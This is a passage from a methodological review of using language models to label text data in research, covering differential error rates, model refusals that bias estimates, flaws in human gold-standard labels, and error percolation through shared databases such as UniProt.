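It also matters whether a new prompt changes the definition or only the phrasing. Camuffo and colleagues changed the wording of concepts, the context, the phrasing of prompts and the model in tasks typical of business strategy research. These changes moved the results by 12 to 85 percentage points. Some altered what the model was supposed to measure, so human coders would probably have answered differently too.

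Rephrasing the prompt is therefore likely to change few labels if the model is capable and the definition is fixed. That is reassuring when the difference being studied is large, but if it is only a point or two, the researcher has to rerun the whole analysis with each version of the prompt.

### Newer models and published papers

All the models in the test of 2,361 hypotheses date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-4o is from 2024. Yang and Wang used only models that anyone can download, which leaves out the strongest commercial ones. Current models are much more capable, so the rate of wrong conclusions has probably fallen, at least on tasks with clear answers. The more recent studies don't show by how much, because they test only a few analyses or measure something else.

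*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on tasks from 14 political science studies. The recent models agreed with careful human coders about as often as the coders agreed with each other. This agreement is a good reason to expect fewer errors, but it doesn't show whether the remaining errors differ between the groups in a study.

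Two papers from autumn 2026 report that the sign of a result can still depend on the labels. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, show across three datasets that the choice of measurement can reverse the sign of regression coefficients. They correct the estimates with human labels, which reduces precision, and then recover much of the lost precision by combining several open models. In *Paying for Too Many Tokens?* (2026), the most accurate setup tested on MELD, a collection of labeled dialogue clips, produced a significant coefficient with the wrong sign.

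*Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for a good model in a related task, writing scripts to prepare survey data. An error in such a script can corrupt a whole variable, but data prepared by the best model, Gemma 4 31B, gave exactly the right coefficients in all six regressions. The worst model, Ministral 3 14B, wrote scripts that ran without warnings but miscoded some values. One coefficient relating economic activity to income changed from −£38.64 to +£10.60.

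Little is known about how many published findings are wrong for this reason. In January 2026, Camuffo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no retractions or major corrections in strategy research caused by unreliable model labels. This is weak evidence that the published results are right, because most such papers are recent and a reader can't detect the errors without relabeling the documents. The large tests above don't measure the published error rate either, because they used human-labeled data to examine what would have happened with model labels. To find the error rate in the published literature, someone would have to take papers that relied on model labels, have people label a random sample of the same documents, and recalculate the results.

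## Whether errors fall more heavily on some groups or outcomes

Labeling errors usually only weaken a comparison when their rates are the same in every group, but unequal rates can exaggerate or reverse it. The results of Baumann and colleagues suggest that unequal rates are common. To find out where and why the rates differ, researchers need records with both a trusted label and the other variables in the analysis.

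### How error rates come to differ

Records about different groups can differ in ways other than length that affect a model's accuracy. A note may quote a patient in a dialect that was rare in the model's training data, or an interpreter may have reduced a long answer to one line. The text may also reveal the study's outcome. If the outcome is length of stay and a note describes a three-week hospital stay, the model may be more likely to label a vague symptom as an adverse event, and its errors will then depend on the outcome.

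In *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023) studied interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts about their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists had labeled 789 of the interviews. The team had GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2 apply 19 of the sociologists' categories, such as whether a parent had religious hopes for the child. The models read English machine translations of the interviews. Interviews held in Rohingya had already been translated into Bengali, so the refugees' words probably went through more translation than the hosts'.

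The team then regressed each model's errors on the family's characteristics, including refugee status, education, income and experience of trauma. The language models' errors were related to these characteristics for many categories. With small classifiers trained on the sociologists' labels, this happened for only 1 category in 19, about what chance would produce.

The errors changed the findings in one category, low educational ambitions. The sociologists' labels showed low ambitions significantly more often among refugees than among hosts, while GPT-3.5's labels showed them less often among refugees, though not significantly. GPT-3.5's labels also showed low ambitions significantly more often when the eldest child was a boy, a difference that the sociologists' labels did not support. Today's models would surely make fewer errors on these interviews, but Ashwin and colleagues suspected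 that some bias would persist as models improved, because interpreting such interviews takes knowledge of the community, which may be scarce in the training data.

### The remote jobs a model missed

Errors can also be related to a study's outcome. Farahat used Qwen 2.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to classify 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as fully remote or not, giving it the title and description but not the salary field. Employers had marked 4,787 of the jobs as remote, and the model missed 2,637 of those, or 55 percent.

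Among similar jobs, the remote ones the model missed paid about 8 log points (roughly 8 percent) more than the remote ones it caught. Part of the reason is that the model missed more remote jobs when postings were long, and longer postings were usually for better-paid jobs. It tended to catch short postings that announced remote work at the top and miss long ones that mentioned it only once. It missed 45 percent of the remote jobs with the shortest fifth of postings and 63 percent of those with the longest fifth.

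Farahat regressed the logarithm of pay on remote status, comparing similar jobs, and then altered the labels to see which errors mattered:

| Labels used | Coefficient | Pay gap in favor of remote jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Employers' own field | 0.150 | 16% |
| Model labels | 0.086 | 9% |
| Model labels with the false positives removed | 0.077 | 8% |
| Model labels with the misses removed | 0.153 | 17% |
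| Model labels with as many misses, but chosen at random | 0.128 | 14% |

Removing the errors in which the model missed a remote job eliminates the bias, while removing the false positives makes it slightly worse. About two-thirds of the bias comes from which remote jobs the model missed, and the rest from how many it missed.

Researchers often check labels by reading a sample of the flagged records to see how many are correct, which measures precision. These labels would have passed easily, because about 95 percent of the flagged postings describe remote jobs. The remote jobs that the model missed are among the roughly 33,000 postings it didn't flag, of which only about 1 in 13 is remote.

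The 55 percent figure overstates the model's reading errors. Only about 27 percent of the missed postings had text stating that the job was remote. Another 51 percent gave no information about where the work was done, and the rest described hybrid or on-site jobs. Even a perfect reading of the text would have missed most of these postings, so length can't be the whole explanation, and a better model would have fixed only part of the problem. Using the location column helped more. Employers had marked 98.6 percent of the postings whose location was just "United States" as remote. Labeling all such postings as remote raised the sensitivity from 45 to 72 percent and the coefficient from 0.086 to 0.124.

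The misses also changed how much weight the regression gave to each group's pay gap. The gap was 0.42 in the tenth of postings where remote work was rarest and 0.05 in the tenth where it was most common. An ordinary regression averages such gaps and gives more weight to the smaller group, here the remote jobs. Their weight was 81 percent using the employers' field, but rose to 92 percent using the model's labels, which made remote jobs look about half as common. This shift accounts for about a fifth of the bias.

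After correction, the gap averaged 0.12 to 0.13 for remote jobs and 0.20 to 0.21 for on-site jobs. If remote work causes these gaps, even a regression with perfect labels would understate what on-site workers could gain by going remote.

### Checking records without seeing the outcome

To correct the estimate, Farahat audited 650 postings. A random sample of 250 would have contained only about 18 of the missed jobs. Farahat therefore sorted the postings into ten groups by how likely the model was to flag a job of that industry, experience level and type of contract, then sampled both flagged and unflagged postings from each. After a first round, most of the further reading followed a rule that Neyman published in 1934:

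postings to read ∝ (postings in the group) × (spread of the correction within the group)

If readers find no errors in a group in the first round, the spread is zero and the rule assigns no further reading there, although a few errors may remain. Farahat avoided this by assuming an error rate of 3/n in such groups, where n is the number of postings already read. This is roughly the highest rate consistent with finding no errors in n postings. The largest group contained 28,500 unflagged postings with no keyword suggesting remote work. Readers checked 336 of them and found no remote jobs, so the error rate in that group is probably below 0.9 percent.

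A person and a language model separately classified each posting, without seeing the salary or the label under test, and quoted the phrase that decided the classification. They agreed on only 67 to 73 percent of the postings, mostly because they differed on what counts as remote. A written rule settled the disagreements.

Hiding the salary appears to have weakened the link between pay and the person's "remote" labels. The person first read 200 of the postings with the salary visible and later reread them without it. With the salary visible, the person was about 10 percentage points more likely to label a job "remote" if it paid twice as much. Without it, the difference was about 3.5 points. A reader who sees the outcome can therefore create the relationship the study is meant to test. The evidence is thin, since the 95 percent interval for that change barely excludes zero and the person had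 also gained practice by the second reading. The language-model reader showed almost no change.

In 6 to 12 percent of postings, deleting every sentence that mentioned pay also deleted the words that showed the job was remote, so Farahat switched to masking only the amounts.

The corrected coefficient was about 0.14, whether Farahat counted postings with no information about the workplace as not remote or classified them by the employers' field. The 95 percent interval runs from about 0.08 to 0.19, which just includes the uncorrected 0.086, so the audit alone doesn't firmly establish that the labels biased the estimate. The employers' field is stronger evidence because it gives a coefficient of 0.150 across all 35,618 postings.

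### Records a model won't label

A model can also bias a study by declining to label some of the records. Suppose 20 percent of patients on the older drug and 30 percent on the new one had an adverse event, and every label the model gives is correct. It labels all the older drug's notes but refuses 30 percent of the new drug's notes that describe an event and 5 percent of those that don't. The new drug's rate among labeled notes is then

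(0.30 × 0.70) / (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 24 percent

and the 10-point gap shrinks to 4 points without a single wrong label. If the model refused notes at these same rates for both drugs, the gap would be 8.4 points, but the odds ratio would stay at its true value of 1.71. A logistic regression can therefore tolerate refusals that depend on the outcome, as long as they depend on it in the same way in each group.

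Pipal and colleagues measured the effect of such refusals on real data. They gave three language models and several older tools the names of 19,998 North Carolina voters and asked for each person's race. The voters had reported their own race to the state, and the voter file also gives their age and party. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled half the voters, and 89.3 percent of those labels were correct. It refused for about 21 percent of voters and answered "Unknown" for most of the others it left unlabeled.

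Much of Haiku's high accuracy came from answering the easier cases. Pyethnicity, an older neural network trained on voter files, correctly classified 78.5 percent of all the voters, but 90.0 percent of those Haiku labeled. Among the half of pyethnicity's labels with the highest confidence, 94.1 percent were correct.

They then used each tool's labels to compare White and Black voters. The true Democratic registration rates were 20.4 percent for White voters and 73.3 percent for Black voters, a gap of 52.9 percentage points, and White voters were 4.3 years older on average.

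| Tool | Labeling rate | Accuracy when it gave a label | Registration gap (true value 52.9 points) | Age gap (true value 4.3 years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.5% | 89.3% | 33.8 | 10.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.7% | 78.6% | 25.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 95.6% | 73.5% | 18.5 | 4.8 |
| Pyethnicity | 100% | 78.5% | 27.2 | 3.8 |
| Haiku, with pyethnicity filling its blanks | 100% | 78.1% | 26.7 | 4.2 |

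Every tool understated the registration gap, by 36 to 65 percent, because each labeled group contained people of other races. More than a quarter of the Black voters Haiku labeled, for instance, got the label "White". BIRDiE, the method described earlier that models race and the outcome together, came within 3 points of the true gap.

The age gap is a warning about accuracy scores. Haiku had the highest accuracy in the table but overstated this gap by 6.0 years, more than any other tool. To separate the effect of the refusals from that of the wrong labels, the team split the bias into two parts:

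total bias = (gap from model labels − true gap among labeled voters) + (true gap among labeled voters − true gap among all voters)

Among the voters Haiku labeled, the age gap based on self-reported race was already 8.7 years. Labeling only some voters therefore added 4.4 years to the gap, while wrong labels added only 1.6. The Black voters for whom Haiku answered "Unknown" averaged 55.0 years old, compared with 50.1 for all Black voters. Older voters may be harder to classify because distinctive first names may be more common among younger people, but the study couldn't confirm this.

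Giving the labeled Black voters more weight can't fix this, because they are younger than the Black voters Haiku left unlabeled. Filling the blanks with pyethnicity's labels almost eliminated the error in the age gap, but it made the registration gap less accurate than with Haiku alone, because pyethnicity added its own mistakes. The team balanced the sample by race, so the figures would differ in other populations. When the team weighted the voters to match North Carolina's electorate, Haiku's overstatement of the age gap grew to 7.4 years.

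### Guessing where a field should stay blank

Pressing a model to answer replaces refusals with guesses. Pipal and colleagues tried several prompts on 200 voters. When they told Haiku that its answers were for academic research, it labeled 82 percent of the voters instead of 50 percent, but the accuracy of its labels fell from 80 to 61 percent. Assuming its original labels stayed the same, fewer than a third of the additional labels were correct.

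The effect was even clearer when Haiku inferred gender from 200 Chinese names written in the Latin alphabet. With the standard prompt, it labeled 8 percent of the names, and 94 percent of those labels were correct. When the team asked which gender each name was more common for, it labeled all of them with 55 percent accuracy, so its additional answers were barely better than chance.

Random guesses mostly weaken a finding, but a model's guesses may depend on other details in the record. If a note doesn't mention smoking and the model infers it from the patient's age, the extracted variable becomes partly a measure of age. In a study of smoking and heart disease, the estimated effect of smoking would then include some of the effect of age.

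Treating a blank as a "no" can also create a difference between groups where none exists. Suppose 40 percent of a hospital's patients smoke, and the rate is the same for those who need an interpreter and those who don't. The notes record smoking status for 90 percent of patients without an interpreter but only 50 percent of those with one, because appointments with an interpreter leave less time for routine questions. If the model labels every undocumented patient a nonsmoker, the measured smoking rate will be 36 percent for patients without an interpreter and 20 percent for those with one.

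Leaving those patients out gives the correct 40 percent in both groups if doctors are equally likely to record smoking status for smokers and nonsmokers. But suppose that, for every 100 patients with an interpreter, doctors record all 40 smokers and only 10 of the 60 nonsmokers. Leaving out the blanks would then give a smoking rate of 80 percent, while treating them as "no" would give the correct 40. The researcher can't tell from the labels which of these cases applies. She needs to know how doctors at the hospital write notes, and she can investigate this only if the model's output shows which records were blank.

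### Evidence that error rates are similar

Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, tested whether gpt-oss-120b, an open model, disagreed with some groups of human annotators more than others. They found little sign that it did in three datasets of judgments about irony, sarcasm and hate speech. The model's error rates ranged across groups from 25 to 39 percent for irony, 23 to 39 percent for sarcasm and 15 to 23 percent for hate speech. Two of the 21 tests were significant at the usual threshold, though chance alone would produce about one, and neither remained significant after correction for the number of tests. They concluded that error did not vary by group in the irony and hate speech data.

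*From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also reports encouraging results. The team asked models and people to estimate what share of women, men or nonbinary people would find an online comment toxic. For all three groups, a GPT model's estimate was closer on average to the group's actual judgment than one person's estimate was. The team expected larger errors for narrower or rarer groups.

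Equal overall error rates can still hide a serious bias, because they don't distinguish misses from false positives. In the hate speech data, the annotators were either Muslim immigrants to the UK or people outside that group. One group labeled 21 percent of the tweets as hate speech and the other 5 percent. Given a prompt that didn't describe the annotator, the model gave a tweet the same label whichever group had judged it, so its labels would show almost no difference between the groups instead of the actual 16 points. Yet with one such prompt, its error rates for the two groups were similar, at 15 and 17 percent.

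The tests may also have missed real differences because some groups were small. In the sarcasm data, for example, the model's error rate with one prompt was 38 percent for Black evaluators, based on 117 labels, and 28 percent for White evaluators, based on 746. The standard error of that gap is

√[0.38 × 0.62/117 + 0.28 × 0.72/746] = 4.8 points

so the 95 percent interval runs from about 1 to 19 points. If there really were a 10-point gap, even a direct comparison of these two groups would detect it only about 17 percent of the time at the stricter threshold that 21 tests require. The result is compatible with equal error rates, but also with a difference large enough to reverse many findings.

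In the main tests by Mehrotra and colleagues, GPT-5.2 estimated how offensive people of different ages found Reddit comments, and it was much less accurate for older people. With ten examples in the prompt, it was off by about 25 percentage points for people aged 50 or over and by 8 points for those under 35. Only about a tenth of the ratings came from the older group, so the 25-point figure is less certain.

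Medical validation samples have the same problem. Suppose people check 1,000 randomly chosen notes, of which 5 percent are from patients who needed an interpreter, and 20 percent of those patients' notes describe an adverse event. That leaves only about 10 events for measuring the model's sensitivity in this group. If the model catches 8 of them, the estimated sensitivity is 80 percent, but the 95 percent interval runs from 44 to 97 percent. Because that interval includes 50 percent, the hospital could report that the model works as well for these patients as for others even if it actually misses half of their events.

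### How to test for differential error

A researcher can test for differential error in her validation sample, but the right test depends on what she wants to know. Ashwin and colleagues regressed the errors on the characteristics of the people studied, which shows whether uncorrected labels would bias a comparison. It doesn't show whether the model's error rates differ between groups, because a model with the same sensitivity everywhere still misses more cases in a group that has more true cases.

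To compare the error rates themselves, she can regress the model label on the truth, the group and the product of the two:

label = a + b × truth + c × group + d × (truth × group)

If the group is coded 1 for the new drug and 0 for the older one, then a is the older drug's false-positive rate, c is how much higher the new drug's false-positive rate is, and c + d is how much higher the new drug's sensitivity is. The error is nondifferential between the drugs if c and d are both zero. In the earlier example, the model's specificity was 0.95 for both drugs, but its sensitivity was 0.80 for the older one and 0.50 for the new one, so c would be 0 and d would be −0.30.

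Precision depends partly on how common the property is, so comparing it between groups does not show whether the model's error rates differ. In Farahat's data, judged against the employers' field, 38 percent of the postings flagged as remote were wrong in the group where remote jobs were rarest, compared with 7 percent in the group where they were most common. Yet the model's false-positive rate was lower in the first group, at 0.3 percent compared with 2.3 percent.

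When the extracted variable is the explanatory one, a researcher should also check whether errors are related to the outcome. She can do this by comparing the outcomes of cases the AI caught with those of cases it missed, and the outcomes of records it wrongly flagged with those of records it correctly left unflagged.

In a related test, Pipal and colleagues calculated what the average age of voters labeled Black would be if age made no difference to labeling among voters of the same self-reported race. For Haiku, the expected average was 49.6 years, but the actual average was 42.3. For the older tools, the two figures differed by less than 2 years.

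These tests need more checked records than many researchers expect. A researcher might check 250 notes for each of two drugs, with true event rates of 20 and 30 percent. If sensitivity is 0.80 and specificity is 0.95 for both drugs, the 95 percent margin of error is about 14 percentage points for the difference in sensitivity and 4 points for the difference in specificity. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in sensitivity from 0.80 in one group to 0.70 in the other, she needs about 290 true events in each group. That means checking about 1,450 notes per group if 20 percent record an event, and 14,500 if 2 percent do.

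A nonsignificant test is therefore weak support for using the labels as they are. She should report the interval and work out whether the largest difference in that interval would change her conclusion. If so, she can use the same checked notes to correct the estimate.

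## Whether human labels are a sound standard of truth

These tests and corrections all treat the human labels as the truth. But people get tired, overlook lines in long notes, disagree on borderline cases and sometimes share a bias. A correction removes the difference between the model's labels and the human labels, so the human errors stay in the estimate.

### What a correction converges on

Let θ be the true share of notes that record an adverse event. Suppose people mark a share s of those notes and wrongly mark a share a of the rest. In total they mark

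r = s·θ + a(1 − θ)

When these human labels are the standard, the two terms of the PPI estimate average E[f] and r − E[f], which add up to r, the share of notes that people mark as containing the event. The corrected estimate therefore converges on r rather than on the true share θ, however good the model is. If people find 90 percent of events (s = 0.9) and wrongly mark 5 percent of the notes without one (a = 0.05), then when 20 of every 100 notes contain an event, they mark 18 of those 20 and 4 of the other 80. The estimate then converges on 22 percent instead of 20 percent.

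Adding more human labels only narrows the interval around the wrong number. With 250 human labels and no model, the standard error is 2.6 points, so the 95 percent interval usually includes the true value, 20. With 10,000 labels, the interval typically runs from 21.2 to 22.8, which excludes it.

If the researcher knew s and a, she could recover θ with the Rogan–Gladen formula, as Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*. In this example, the formula gives (0.22 − 0.05)/(0.9 − 0.05), or 20 percent, with a standard error 18 percent larger than that of the uncorrected estimate. But she can't learn s and a from one reading of each note. If people mark 22 percent of the notes, the true rate may be 22 percent and their reading perfect, or the true rate may be 44 percent and they may be catching only half the events.

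Human errors affect a comparison in the same way as a model's errors, so they do less harm if they occur at the same rates in both groups. The table shows their effect on the comparison of the two drugs, assuming the correction otherwise works perfectly.

| Human error rates | Older drug | New drug | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 20% | 30% | 10 |
| s = 0.9 and a = 0.05 for both drugs | 22% | 30.5% | 8.5 |
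| The same, but s = 0.6 for the new drug | 22% | 21.5% | −0.5 |

The last row is plausible because long notes are hard for both people and models. If both miss the same events, their high agreement will be falsely reassuring.

Human errors also distort a model's measured accuracy. A perfect model judged against the readers with s = 0.9 and a = 0.05 would appear to have a sensitivity of 82 percent, because those readers mark 22 of every 100 notes and 4 of those 22 record no event.

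### How often people get it wrong

*WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) measured errors in human labels at the language-learning company Duolingo. Annotators had tagged large batches of short sentences with attributes of the speaker, such as "parent" or "vegetarian". The team then had a sample relabeled under more detailed guidelines. Compared with the new labels, the original ones had a precision above 0.9 for eight of the nine attributes, but their recall (sensitivity) was often around 0.5 and exceeded 0.8 only for "male" and "female".

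Those recall figures probably overstate how much annotators usually miss. The team oversampled sentences on which a model had disagreed with the original label, and some of the apparent misses reflect the new guidelines rather than annotator error. Still, the pattern makes sense for a rare attribute, because a tired annotator who skips a sentence leaves it untagged.

Suppose people reading the older drug's notes catch half the events and wrongly mark an event in 1 percent of the notes without one. Their precision is 93 percent, but they report a rate of 10.8 percent when the true rate is 20 percent. A model with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 happens to give exactly 20 percent without correction, so correcting it against the human labels would make an accurate estimate far too low.

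The original Duolingo labels also show how human errors can differ between groups. For "male" and "female", the original labels matched the new ones almost perfectly in Japanese and Italian but little better than chance in English and Chinese. Much of the difficulty with these two tags was deciding whether to infer a speaker's gender from their partner's. A study that used the original labels to compare languages would partly have measured differences in how labelers made that decision.

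Models can help find human labeling mistakes. In *Humans Hallucinate Too*, Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025) put a text and its human label among the examples in a prompt, then asked the model to label the same text. The model could copy the label, so if it gave a different one, they treated the human label as suspect and the model's as a possible replacement. When they replaced labels in an emotion dataset with random ones, the more capable models copied far fewer of them, and their answers were closer to the original human labels than to the random ones.

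Random labels are often absurd, so this test shows that the method catches absurd labels but is weaker evidence that it catches plausible mistakes. Small classifiers also performed better on the corrected data, but that could be simply because a model's labels are more uniform and easier to predict.

In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), experts settled cases where models and crowd workers had rated the same summaries differently. The experts' ratings were usually closer to the models' ratings than to the crowd workers'. Expert labels can be unreliable too, as Hardy found in *All that Glitters* for ratings of classroom teaching.

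### When raters disagree about an explanatory variable

Random disagreement among raters causes a different problem when the extracted variable is used to explain an outcome. *Correcting Toward the Wrong Target* (2025) studies features of television advertisements, such as whether an ad tells a story. The *reliability* of a rating is the share of its variance that reflects real differences between the ads. If the human ratings have a reliability of 0.6 and the errors are random, a true slope of 1.0 becomes 0.6. Correcting the model's estimate against these ratings pulls it toward 0.6, and a larger validation sample doesn't fix this. If the model's ratings have a reliability of 0.8, the uncorrected slope of 0.8 is closer to the truth.

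The study tested this with 10,489 nationally aired ads and 14,164 human annotations. On some features, uncorrected model labels gave coefficients closer to a reliability-adjusted benchmark than human labels did, especially where raters disagreed most. The benchmark is itself an estimate, so this result is only suggestive. An earlier version, *(Mis)Measuring the Drivers of Ad Performance* by Overgoor, Knight and Bart, also reports model estimates that were significant in the opposite direction to the human ones. Further training the model on the human annotations largely fixed this and revealed effects that noise in the human labels had hidden. Such training can average out raters' random errors, but not the errors they share.

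The proposed remedy is to use a second independent rater's scores as an instrumental variable for the first rater's. It fails if both raters tend to make the same mistake, such as scoring any ad with a celebrity as telling a story.

### Readers who see the model's answer first

People can review the model's labels instead of reading each note from scratch. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested the effect of this kind of review in an experiment with 410 annotators. The main part used 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about vaccination. Five people chose which of 20 themes applied to each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

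| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GPT-4's themes that people also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's F1 score, with these human labels as the truth | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Excerpts labeled "basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |

The suggestions didn't save time. People still accepted more than 80 percent of GPT-4's themes when they knew the suggestions came from AI. Some of the changes may have been improvements, since people overlook things, but the experiment had no independent truth to check them against. Experts might also resist the suggestions more than crowd workers do on such a subjective task. But labels that people produce this way can't be used to test the model that suggested them.

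Human labels also distort a correction when the people making them have seen the model's labels. In the two-drug example, the gap is −1.5 points under the model's labels, and correcting the errors that people find adds 11.5 points, which brings it to 10. If readers who see the model's labels accept half of its mistakes, they will find only 5.75 points of error, and the corrected gap will be 4.3. The interval will probably be narrower too, because the human and model labels will differ less often. Gao and colleagues avoided this by revealing the model's output only after their annotators had decided.

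### Paid annotators who use a model

Hiding the model's labels from annotators doesn't help if they consult a model themselves. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid 44 MTurk workers to summarize medical abstracts. Their paper, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimates that the workers used a language model for 33 to 46 percent of the 46 summaries.

In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) later looked for AI use among participants in a survey about drones, run in July and August 2025. They flagged people who repeatedly copied questions and pasted in answers, or who admitted using AI. These made up 8 percent of 50 participants on Prolific, a platform popular with academics, and 84 percent of 49 on MTurk. Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used a model, and about 41 percent of the MTurk participants had closely related internet addresses, which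 suggests that some were working together.

Both studies asked people to write, and workers may use models less when they only have to click "yes" or "no". If the same shares did apply, and the workers' model made the same mistakes as the researcher's, the corrected gap between the drugs would be

gap = −1.5 + (1 − c) × 11.5

where c is the share of human labels that come from the model. On Prolific it would be 9.1 points, and on MTurk 0.4.

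Copying is also harder to detect in labels, which contain no prose to analyze. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking whether a worker's answers match other workers' more closely than the model's labels alone would explain. Careful readers notice some of the same things that the model misses, so their answers show this extra agreement, which labels copied from the model lack.

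### Facts, definitions and opinions

We have assumed so far that each record has a true label, which is reasonable for a fact such as whether a patient had a rash. But even a fact needs a definition. For example, a job with one office day a month may or may not count as remote, depending on how "remote" is defined.

Many labels for a concept like protest depend on how it is defined. Halterman and Keith (2026), in *What is a protest anyway?*, compared four codebooks used in political science. One excludes events where protesters are violent, while another counts riots as protests. An article about young people smashing shop windows can therefore have two correct labels, depending on the codebook. Halterman and Keith distinguish a *scoring error*, in which someone misapplies the definition, from a *conceptualization error*, in which the written definition doesn't match what the researcher means.

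A correction can fix scoring errors but not a wrong definition. In one simulation, peaceful protests raised an outcome by 1 and violent events lowered it by 5. The researcher meant to count only peaceful protests, but an incomplete codebook led the experts to count both. DSL then gave a biased estimate even when the simulated model made no scoring errors. With a complete codebook, it was unbiased even when the model got 20 percent of labels wrong. The size of the bias depends on the numbers chosen for the simulation, but checking the labels would not remove it, because the experts correctly applied the wrong definition. Human annotators might have asked whether violent events count, whereas a model usually just returns a label.

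For other concepts, the target is what a population thinks. Mehrotra and colleagues treat the offensiveness of online comments this way and estimate a separate average for each group of people:

θ_g = average rating among people in group g

Annotators under 30 gave one comment mocking women's studies the highest rating for offensiveness, while most of those over 50 gave it the lowest. Neither group was wrong, and a majority vote would hide their disagreement. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which uses human labels to correct estimates based on AI labels, still works if the researcher applies it to each group separately. In one test, confidence intervals based on GPT-5.2's ratings alone contained the age groups' true averages 12 to 53 percent of the time, depending on the prompt, compared with 95 percent after PPI correction.

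The soundness of the labels then depends on whether the annotators represent the population. A handful of people may not. Amin and colleagues found that one model estimate of how many women would call a comment toxic was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's answers. But that average is easy to match because so small a sample is imprecise. If 40 percent of women find a comment toxic, the share in a random sample of four will typically be off by 24 points, compared with 7 points in a sample of 50. They also found that people can be better than the model at detecting how groups differ, which is often what a researcher wants to know.

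### Better human labels, or a different claim

Researchers who want to keep the human standard recommend using several readers who work independently, without seeing the model's label or, as in the audit of LinkedIn postings, the outcome. Suppose three readers each catch 90 percent of events (s = 0.9) and wrongly mark 5 percent of other notes (a = 0.05). If their errors are unrelated, their majority vote would catch 97 percent of events and wrongly mark 0.7 percent of other notes. The measured rate would then be 20.0 percent when the true rate is 20 percent.

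A majority vote among three readers doesn't help when each overlooks half the events, because the majority still finds only half. For facts that are easy to miss, it is better to collect every passage that any reader found and have an expert decide whether each one counts. If the three readers miss events independently, together they would find 87.5 percent of the events.

Reading each note more than once leaves less money for additional notes. If the researcher can afford 250 readings for the older drug, one reading each of 250 notes gives a typical error of 3.3 points, including the bias, while three readings each of 83 notes give 4.4. With 5,000 readings, the typical error is 2.1 points with single readings and 1.0 with triple readings. A small study may therefore do better with single readings, plus an expert review of a random subset to estimate s and a.

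Another option is to treat no label as the truth. Three yes/no labels per record produce eight possible patterns, whose shares provide seven independent numbers. These are just enough to estimate the true share of yeses and each labeler's two error rates, if the labelers' errors are unrelated among records with the same true answer. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) similarly combines several imperfect labels. In a simulation comparing the tone of political ads on Facebook and television, its method had almost no bias and 94.8 percent coverage with three labels. Its typical error was 0.063, compared with 0.045 using the trusted labels. The result is more encouraging because the simulation didn't require the errors to be unrelated, but mistakes shared by labelers could still bias the estimates.

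When labels are judgments, the researcher can publish the codebook, report how often readers disagreed and repeat the analysis with each reader's labels. If the finding holds with every reader's labels, it doesn't depend on which reader is right. With one set of adjudicated labels, she can claim a result about "populist speeches" as her codebook defines them. To claim that the public sees those speeches as populist, she needs labels from a representative sample of the public.

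Defenders of model labels can instead treat the model as a measuring instrument, like an index that counts keywords in newspapers. The variable is then defined as the score that a particular model gives with a particular prompt, so it has no labeling error. A researcher can claim, for example, that speeches with higher scores received more applause, and others can check this if they can still run the same version of the model. The score may also be useful for prediction.

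But she can't then say that populism wins applause. The model may give higher scores to longer speeches or those from certain parties, and applause may depend on length or party instead. To rule this out, she has to compare the scores with something outside the model. Asirvatham and colleagues themselves defend GPT's ratings by showing that they agree with human labels. The instrument view is even less useful for adverse events, because a doctor choosing between two drugs needs to know how many patients were harmed, not how many notes a model flagged.

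## Whether errors spread through shared scientific databases

Researchers often put their data in shared databases, where other teams reuse it without reading the original documents. Suppose the researcher publishes her labels for the two drugs, made by the model that missed more of the new drug's adverse events. Five teams analyze them, and all find that the new drug looks slightly safer. A reader might take this for replication, although all five results come from the same wrong labels.

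Errors spread further when people fill in new records from old ones. A model predicts a value for one record, and the database stores the value without noting where it came from. Software then copies it to similar records, and later users mistake the copies for independent confirmation. Suppose a method chooses correctly between two equally likely values 80 percent of the time. If three independent uses agree, the odds that they are right are 64 to 1 (4 × 4 × 4). If two of the three are copies of the first, the odds are still 4 to 1.

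### How errors percolate

Protein databases are the best-documented case. Laboratories can read a protein's amino acid sequence much faster than they can find out what the protein does. UniProt, the most widely used database of protein functions, held about 246 million records in 2024 (Bateman, Martin and colleagues, *UniProt*, 2024). Estimates of the share linked to experimental data range from less than 0.5 to 15 percent (de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues, *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions*, 2025). For most other proteins, software infers the *annotation*, the description of what the protein does, from proteins with similar sequences. This often works, but proteins with similar sequences can have different functions.

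In 2002, Walter Gilks and colleagues modeled what happens when the copied annotation is itself a copy, and called the process *error percolation*. Gilks, Audit and colleagues (2005), in *Percolation of annotation errors through hierarchically structured protein sequence databases*, extended the model to databases with several levels. A much simpler version shows the logic. If each copy has a probability ε of introducing a new error, and nobody repairs old ones, the share of annotations still correct after k copies is

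(1 − ε)ᵏ

With ε = 0.05, 95 percent are correct after one copy and 60 percent after ten.

The length of these chains depends on which records the software copies from. Let q be the share of new records that a laboratory tests, and x the share of existing records that are wrong. If the software fills in the untested records from existing ones chosen at random,

P(new record is wrong) = (1 − q)[x + (1 − x)ε]

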